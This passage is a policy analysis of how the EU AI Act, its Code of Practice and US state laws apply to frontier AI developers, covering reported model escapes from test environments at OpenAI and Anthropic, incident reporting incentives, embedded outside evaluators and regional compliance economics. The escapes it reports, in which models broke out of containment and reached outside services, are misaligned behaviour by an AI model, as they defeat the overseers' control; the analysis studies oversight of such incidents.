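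The Commission could also avoid the dispute by treating the escapes as evidence about models that the companies do sell. If a company's test environment failed to contain one model, its risk assessment for a similar model on the market may be wrong too. Bloomberg's sources suggested more broadly that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin proposes relying on the Code, in which both companies promised to report serious incidents and reassess risks after them. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover a test, either company could reply that the Code doesn't either.

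OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline. But Soares says it failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

Whether the exemption covers internal testing matters most for best practice, because the leading developers test their most powerful models internally for months, and some of those models may never reach customers. If the exemption covers all of that work, the AI Act will leave some of the most dangerous activity to voluntary policies while applying strict rules to products.

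### Pressure on the leaders

The publicly known safety cases concern the companies that ranked first and second in the AI Safety Index. No comparable case against Mistral, which ranked last, has become public, though the Commission may be pressing weaker developers in confidential dialogues. The copyright requests did go to companies that had done too little.

Starting with Anthropic and OpenAI makes sense because they have some of the most capable models, so a failure at either could do more damage than one at a less advanced company. Enforcement against them could also raise the minimum for other developers. The Code requires state-of-the-art testing, and if the AI Office decides that OpenAI's test environment must meet some standard, it can expect the same elsewhere.

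A regulator that acts on disclosed incidents will receive the most reports from the companies that look hardest for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten escapes in a year, and each reports every escape it notices. One monitors its tests closely and reports nine, while the other reports two. The more careful company then appears more than four times as dangerous. Punishing it for the nine reports would give both companies a reason to look less closely.

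The AI Office could reduce this problem by counting a prompt, complete report in a company's favour and treating failure to monitor as a breach in itself. It could also ask every developer of a systemic-risk model the same questions about its test environments, whether or not the company has reported an escape. The GDPR's effect on websites lasted best where regulators watched most closely, and without such questions weaker developers may conclude that nobody is watching them.

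### Checking what developers declare

A company that sells a model in the EU is the first to decide whether the model counts as a systemic-risk model, what its risks are, and whether an incident is serious enough to report. OpenAI's missing report from May shows how this arrangement can fail even at a company with a large safety staff. The three groups behind November's open letter want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

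Some declarations are easier to check than others.

The strictest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer must tell the Commission when it knows that it is building such a model, but it calculates the amount itself. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether Mistral Large 4 passed the threshold.

Test results are easier to check, because the AI Office can repeat a test if it has enough access. But a unit of 36 people can't repeat every test, and repeating one shows little about the tests a company never ran.

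**Repairs after an incident** are harder to verify. Pandit warns that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and switched to another. An inspector would need to see the new test environment and try to break out of it. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the problem.

Decisions inside a company, such as overruling a safety team, leave little trace in a model or its test scores. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best source of information about such decisions. It has also set up a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

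The Commission's powers are strong enough for most of these checks. Refusing an information request is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the Commission has too few people who know what to look for. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants it to give the office more resources, expertise and political backing.

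### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors who work inside the company could fill part of this gap. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

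In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This improves best practice, at least on paper. None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had promised to let evaluators report without interference. An evaluator who receives a finished model for a few weeks also learns little about how the company behaves when a test goes wrong, whereas someone inside the company may see it happen.

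Four events could explain why both companies acted in the autumn.

| Possible cause | Date | Time before Anthropic's announcement | Time before OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic disclose escapes | July | At least 10 weeks | At least 15 weeks |
| The AI Office asks about outside evaluators | Late August | About 7 weeks | About 12 weeks |
| An Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning | September | At least 2 weeks | At least 6 weeks |
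| Developers sign a voluntary accord with the White House | 29 September | About 2 weeks | About 7 weeks |

All four came before both announcements, so the dates alone can't settle the question. In Anthropic's case, they do make the last two causes less likely, because a company would probably need more than two weeks to negotiate access for six outsiders to its most sensitive work. But staff may have pressed for this access privately much earlier, and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation shows only when one disagreement became public. Reuters reported that the White House set its deadline for hiring outside auditors on 3 December, after both announcements.

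The law is more directly connected here, because the AI Office had asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators. But neither company had to give outsiders continuing access to its internal work, since ordinary tests of each model could have satisfied the Code.

The escapes match the content of the new arrangements most closely. They happened inside the companies, during tests that no customer could see, so the public had to rely on the companies' own accounts. But Anthropic had already promised in February to have outsiders review some risk reports, so the escapes may have widened an existing plan.

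OpenAI changed more. In May it wrote in its legal framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and six months later it had agreements with four groups. The escapes, the AI Office's questions and Anthropic's example all came between those dates, and the escapes prompted many of the questions, so their effects are hard to separate. Most likely, the escapes created the need for outside input and regulation made that need harder to ignore, but the companies' records of when negotiations began would be much better evidence than their announcement dates.

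These arrangements make developers' own accounts easier to check, but they could make it harder for the AI Office to find clearly independent experts. When the Commission appoints an independent expert, it must consider whether that expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous twelve months. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and several of the best-known now have agreements with the companies the office may investigate, though such agreements don't automatically disqualify them.

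### California's narrower reach

OpenAI rejected a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex from The Midas Project, a private group. The complaint shows how outsiders can use a published framework. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so the complaint doesn't show how the state would judge a framework.

The escapes may not have triggered SB 53's duty to report incidents, because the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only in narrow circumstances. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks from its internal use of models. California could therefore hold a company to its promises about unreleased models, whereas the EU might first have to win an argument about research.

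Outsiders should learn more in 2027, when the state's emergency services office must start publishing yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives. The summaries will not name companies.

### Small developers on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for signs that the AI Act had affected people who publish AI models. The researchers searched 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe public models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face. Two people read every match and agreed on 95 percent of the cards before discussing the rest.

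Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,128 contained statements about compliance or responsibility: 955 on models, 116 on datasets and 57 on apps. Most of the statements were a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners wrote that their model complied, and others that users were responsible for obeying the law. Few explained what they had done to comply.

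The rest included tools for checking compliance and material about the Act. Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner believed that the Act itself sets a computing threshold for general-purpose models, but the threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

The study also covered discussions between users. Fifteen threads alleged violations, but one person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three threads. In another thread, an owner explained that it had retired two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion partly to prepare for the AI Act, a small example of a rule leading to products being withdrawn instead of improved.

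A card that doesn't mention the Act is not evidence of a violation. The model duties apply only to general-purpose models, and much of what people share on Hugging Face is something else, such as a dataset. Free, open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. A developer can publish these without naming the law, or put them on its own website. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. The study excluded text in languages other than English, so it would have missed a statement in French or German.

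The absence of any mention of the Act isn't evidence of compliance either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier research in which fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card, and they doubt that everyone who relies on the open-source exemption qualifies for it. They suggest that Hugging Face could automatically check whether a model needs documents under the Act and offer its owner a template. That would probably produce many more mentions of the law, but someone would still have to check whether the statements were true.

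## Developers and governments outside the EU regime

Eight of the nine developers in the latest AI Safety Index have their headquarters outside the EU. They can sell AI models in the rest of the world whatever the EU decides. The AI Act's effect on the minimum and the best practice therefore depends partly on how these companies respond to a law that covers only some of their customers.

### When the Act reaches a foreign developer

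A developer based outside the EU comes under the Act's model rules when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model, for payment or free of charge, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Examples in the Commission's guidelines include selling access through an API, building the model into a chatbot, and putting it in a public repository. Such a developer must normally also appoint a representative in the EU.

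A company can stay outside these rules by clearly excluding the EU, for instance in its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models from 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though terms like these can't stop people there from downloading a copy.

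### One standard, two versions or no sale

A developer outside the EU has three lawful choices: follow the EU's rules everywhere, make a separate version for the EU, or stay out of the EU market.

Suppose a developer earns €500 million a year from EU customers before it pays for compliance, and compliance costs €60 million. If it applies the EU's rules worldwide, it also loses €80 million elsewhere, because its models come out later and refuse more requests. That leaves €360 million (€500 million − €60 million − €80 million). If it keeps a separate EU version, it avoids the €80 million loss but pays €150 million for extra training, testing and upkeep. The table adds two variations, in millions of euros a year.

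| | EU profit before costs | Compliance | Loss elsewhere | Second version | Result: one standard | Result: EU version | Result: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that changes how the model is trained | 500 | 60 | 80 | 150 | **360** | 290 | 0 |
| Rule that changes only release dates | 500 | 60 | 80 | 5 | 360 | **435** | 0 |
| Developer with few EU customers | 100 | 60 | 80 | 150 | −40 | −110 | **0** |

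The compliance cost is the same for one standard and for two versions, so the choice between them depends on whether the loss elsewhere is smaller than the cost of a second version. The compliance cost affects only whether the developer stays in the EU. In the first row, the developer stays as long as its EU profit exceeds €140 million.

A developer might also stay and ignore the rule. With worldwide revenue of €20 billion, it risks a fine of up to €600 million. Ignoring the rule earns more on average than the €360 million from complying, unless the chance of a maximum fine is above about 23 percent a year. If the Commission also took the model off the market for the year, that threshold would fall to about 13 percent. Weak enforcement can therefore remove the incentive to comply, even in a large market.

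### Bradford's conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article to explain why companies often follow EU rules in countries that don't require them. Bradford set out five conditions for the effect. The regulating region must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move to another country, such as sales to consumers, unlike investors' money. It must also be impractical or too expensive for companies to make different products for different regions.

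*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapts these conditions to AI. It separates the absolute size of the EU market, which determines whether a company stays, from its relative size, which affects whether the company also sells the compliant product elsewhere. It also describes "early forking", where a rule affects a decision so early in development that a company selling different versions would have to maintain two product lines from then on. This makes the company more likely to adopt one standard.

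Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU through companies' own choices, especially for products the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought rules on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were among the most likely to spread. They were less sure about foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. They thought it plausible that rules affecting these models would spread if complying required fundamental changes to the models and the market for high-risk products grew a great deal.

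Nobody can properly test these predictions yet. Siegmann and Anderljung analysed the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. Their framework is still useful for today's model rules. The EU's big market and the dominance of a few multinational companies in the industry favour a Brussels effect, but the AI Office's small staff counts against one.

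### What a developer can confine to Europe

A developer will probably follow some EU rules worldwide and others only in the EU, because the cost of a second version varies so much between safety measures.

| Measure | Can a developer limit it to the EU? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | Rarely | It would have to train a second model |
| Protecting model files from theft | Rarely | A thief can attack the least secure site, and a stolen copy works anywhere |
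| Risk committees and internal audit | Rarely | The company has one board and one management |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Only its response to the results | The results describe the same model everywhere |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | It can change them according to the user's location |
| Release dates | Yes | It can launch in each region separately |
| Reports to officials | Yes | Only the AI Office receives them |

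The measures most likely to spread, such as security and training, are among the hardest for outsiders to see, so public evidence may understate the Act's effect on conduct outside the EU. It could also overstate the effect if a company publishes one global framework but applies the costly parts only in Europe.

The Code requires a signatory to report on a model by the time it goes on the EU market, so a company could launch in the United States first and complete its European assessment in the following weeks, while millions of Americans already use the model. The later European release would do little to protect Europeans from the most serious risks. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could use the American version, and a resulting pandemic could spread to Europe.

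### Meta's refusal

Meta's reasons for refusing the Code were political as well as legal. Kroet reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan shared the concerns of European chief executives who had asked for more time to comply. He predicted that the EU's overreach would "throttle" work on frontier AI in Europe and hold back European businesses that wanted to build on the models.

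Meta could have signed only part of the Code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Two weeks later, xAI signed only the safety chapter and, as TechInformed reported, criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach". Meta refused every chapter, which suggests that it objected to more than the copyright rules.

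Meta was slow to accept American oversight too. By June 2026 it was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). This is consistent with a general preference for avoiding outside review, and a dislike of the EU can't explain it. Meta will still make detailed promises in a document it controls, as its expanded framework of April 2026 shows.

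Meta refused the Code but still launched its AI agent, Muse, in the EU. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that the agent was available across the bloc. The US launch was on 8 September, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026), so EU users waited 90 days. UK users waited about two weeks less, which suggests that most of the delay had little to do with the AI Act.

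In October Meta also released Muse Wonder, which it considers a match for ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, writes that Meta's duties under the Act depend on whether it publishes the model's parameters, because free and open models are exempt from some of the required documentation. That exemption applies only to models without systemic risk, which rules out frontier models, as Constantin (2026) had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta believes, publishing its parameters would not exempt Meta from the strictest duties.

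### Late and missing models

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on whether developers avoid the EU. It compared the release of 375 language models between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate of any company, at roughly 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

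Figueiredo (2026) reports that the GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and that the researchers found no strong evidence of delays due to the AI Act. The UK figure supports this, because the UK kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no AI Act. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI suggests this was because companies had built up their compliance teams and regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

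Few of the delays affected the best model of the day. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but European programmers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start, so businesses building products on it were not delayed.

The study ends two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. The count also gives a minor model the same weight as a major one, and it can't include models that companies never built because they expected trouble in Europe.

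Companies say they delay launches in the EU out of caution about the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. Many European policymakers suspect them of doing so to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations. GovAI found that delays decreased as the AI Act's duties approached, which suggests that protest against the Act was not the main motive.

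Some prominent cases in which Europeans couldn't use an AI product had nothing to do with the AI Act. Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reported that Apple withheld its new Siri from European iPhones and iPads in June 2026 because of the Digital Markets Act. On 12 June, the US government issued an export directive that blocked access to two of Anthropic's most capable models for anyone who wasn't a US citizen, including Europeans. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quoted one reaction, "wake-up call", in its headline.

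### Chinese developers and downloadable models

No Chinese company was among the Code's first signatories in August 2025, and the European Commission still listed none in September 2026. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies at the start, and a year later there were 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI.

Many leading Chinese models are free to download. A developer that puts such a model in a public repository in the course of business, without excluding the EU, has probably placed it on the EU market. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must meet the same testing, security and incident-reporting requirements as OpenAI. But a company that gives its model away earns little from Europeans, so its case resembles the third row of the table above. The Commission can threaten to fine it or order the model off the market, but a fine is hard to collect from a company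 with no European business, and people keep the copies they have downloaded.

Downloadable models can also reduce what the Code requires of companies that comply with it. The Code's security commitment doesn't cover models less capable than one anyone can download, so each time a Chinese developer outside the Code publishes a stronger model, signatories may be able to stop protecting more of their own older or smaller ones.

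China has its own rules, with different priorities. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services open to the Chinese public to follow official limits on content. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they have little effect on a copy of a model that someone runs in Germany. A national framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and AI assistance with weapons, but it is guidance without penalties.

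A Chinese developer may face strict supervision at home over what its chatbot says about politics, but much less over whether its model could help a foreigner make a weapon. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the US government to copy EU law, because it had often done so before, for example on chemicals and personal data. They also noted that China had moved ahead of the EU in regulating recommendation algorithms, so it had less to copy.

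### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A developer outside the regime can also influence leading developers, because several of those developers' frameworks let them relax their safeguards when a competitor lacks them. Anthropic included such a clause in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind added a related provision in September 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

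The developers' main defence is that safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Suppose a developer's model would create a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards and 1 percent with them. If it is the only such model, the safeguards remove 3 percentage points of risk. But suppose a competitor has already released a similar model without safeguards, which creates the 4 percent risk by itself. Most attackers would use that one, so the careful developer's model might add 0.5 points without safeguards and 0.1 with them. Its safeguards would then remove only 0.4 points, and they would still annoy customers and cost money.

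The argument is weaker when several companies use it. If five careful developers each drop their safeguards for this reason, the total risk rises from 4.5 to 6.5 percent, even though each can truthfully say it added very little. The figures also assume the models are close substitutes. A model that is slightly better at planning an attack, or easier to use, could add much more than 0.5 points.

Developers have attached conditions to these clauses, and OpenAI's are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If OpenAI keeps to these conditions, best practice could fall towards the competitor's level but not reach it.

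These conditions still leave the decision to a company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards. The company has to judge how dangerous a competitor's model is, often without seeing the competitor's tests. A downloadable model makes the problem worse because nobody can recall it, so the reason for lower safeguards is permanent.

The Code limits how signatories can use such a clause in the EU, since they must still keep risks acceptable by its standards. But a company can vary some measures by region, including filters on requests and answers. A developer could keep these filters in Europe and loosen them elsewhere, which would formally preserve best practice in the EU while lowering it for most of the world's users.

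### American states write down what companies already do

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, but several states have acted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, compared six state bills with the Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine texts, developers would write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks.

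CSIS found that the modest bills, which mirror industry practice, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 became law a year later without those provisions. While debating SB 53, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators and then removed it.

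New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost provisions before it became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to remove mandatory outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk. Its scope now matches that of SB 53's heaviest duties.

| | Outside evaluation | Large-scale manipulation | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
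|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Usually required | Covered | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Developer discloses whether it used any | Not covered | 15 days |
| New York RAISE | Developer discloses whether it used any | Not covered | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Not covered | 15 days |

All three state texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

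Illinois is an exception to the pattern because its legislators kept outside evaluation mandatory in their bill. CSIS warns that the bill's penalties for evaluators who break its rules could discourage independent researchers from conducting evaluations.

A law that copies industry practice can make weaker developers adopt what leading ones already do, but it requires little change from the leaders. High thresholds limit even the effect on weaker developers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations by May 2026, while around fifteen more had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Other estimates of SB 53's reach are higher, such as Brookings's count of five to eight companies. Under either estimate, a small developer with a dangerous model could escape the American laws' main duties, whereas the AI Office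 can designate such a model as a systemic risk.

CSIS thinks the similarities between these laws and the Code probably aren't a Brussels effect, though they look like one. The 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the same companies, campaigners and academics took part on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. Prović likewise describes the Code as giving legal weight to existing international norms more than exporting new ones.

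Prović works for the AI Office, and one of CSIS's two authors advises a political group in the European Parliament. Both might be expected to play up the EU's influence, so their doubts about it are more credible. But CSIS also wants Congress to build on the state laws, and American politicians would be less likely to do so if they thought the ideas were European.

The evidence that the EU's Code has influenced American law is weak so far. One sign of influence would be an American bill with a requirement that the Code introduced and industry had not already adopted. Coverage of manipulation is the clearest candidate, but none of the American bills has it. Mandatory outside evaluation has spread to Illinois, but SB 1047 proposed duties for outside auditors in 2024, before the Code existed. SB 53 seems to have influenced other states more than the Code has. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect"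 in which California settled on a version that companies would tolerate, and New York and Massachusetts then moved towards it.

Congress could extend that version to the whole country. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act with the same basic duties. The draft would also stop states from making their own laws on AI development for three years. It would raise the minimum in states with no law, but could block stricter laws such as Illinois's.

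### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Both have signed the EU's whole Code, which Meta refused to sign, so whether a company signs one set of commitments is a poor guide to whether it will sign another.

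Unlike the AI Act, the accord has no legal force (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding".

Outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps a pledge like this without an independent check, and few developers had promised regular outside reviews in their frameworks. If the accord led more of them to hire auditors with real access who publish their findings, it could raise the minimum for outside checks more than SB 53 does. But the audits might show little more than that a safety team exists if each company wrote its auditor's instructions.

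Even without fines, the government can put pressure on AI developers. It buys AI services, and the June export directive showed that it can cut off a developer's foreign customers overnight. But this pressure depends on the president's priorities, and a company can't know in advance what will trigger it.

### American resistance and a search for agreement

The Trump administration has opposed both the EU's rules and stricter rules at home. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that when the Code's first signatories became public in August 2025, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

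Anthropic's Mythos model made the administration somewhat more willing to examine models before release. The company restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because the model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. The White House considered a compulsory review of such models but chose a voluntary one in June. By then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let a federal centre test their models before release. European officials had less access, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes their wait.

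The EU wants an international agreement so that its companies and citizens don't depend on rules that apply only within its borders. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep pursuing one despite American opposition. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to oversee AI safety. Twenty other countries signed their proposal, and the EU supports it.

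European leaders became more hopeful after the American elections in November 2026, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw working with the new Congress as a chance to discuss global rules but warned that it would take time, according to Uuk. Virkkunen is pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed a separate Technology Stability Board for AI.

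If a body that only monitors AI tested models from every country by the same methods, a developer could no longer decide alone that a competitor's model was dangerous enough to justify weaker safeguards. The body would need access to Chinese and American models, and both governments would have to agree to that. A treaty setting common minimum safeguards would do more, but nothing in the current talks suggests that one is close.

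### A handicap or a model for others

Critics of the AI Act argue that a regional law holds back the region's own companies. American and French developers have the same duties for models they sell in the EU, but European developers usually depend more on European customers, so they can't realistically stay out of the EU market. They are also smaller. If compliance cost every developer €20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company with sales of €500 million and 0.1 percent for one with sales of €20 billion.

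The AI Act reduces this problem by reserving its strictest duties for the most capable models, which few European companies build. It would harm other European businesses mainly by delaying their access to foreign models, as Kaplan predicted. GovAI's figures suggest that this harm has been modest and comes mostly from the GDPR. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November argued that fully enforcing the Act would benefit European companies.

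Supporters hope other governments will copy the Act once they see that it works. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported in September that the Act had gone from a blueprint to a "cautionary tale" because of delays, small budgets and fears about competitiveness. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate more, given the possible cost if other countries did not follow.

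Even laws that other governments copy may change little. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which more than a dozen countries imitated although it had led to few significant court cases in the EU. A foreign legislature could likewise adopt the AI Act's wording without creating an office that can test a model.

European companies are at less of a disadvantage if developers follow EU rules on training and security worldwide, because their foreign competitors then bear similar costs everywhere. If developers apply the rules only in Europe, the disadvantage grows and other governments have less reason to adopt similar rules. The AI Office can influence which of these happens through what it chooses to enforce. Demanding better protection of model files would probably change practice worldwide, while demanding longer reports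 would mostly change what developers submit to the Office.
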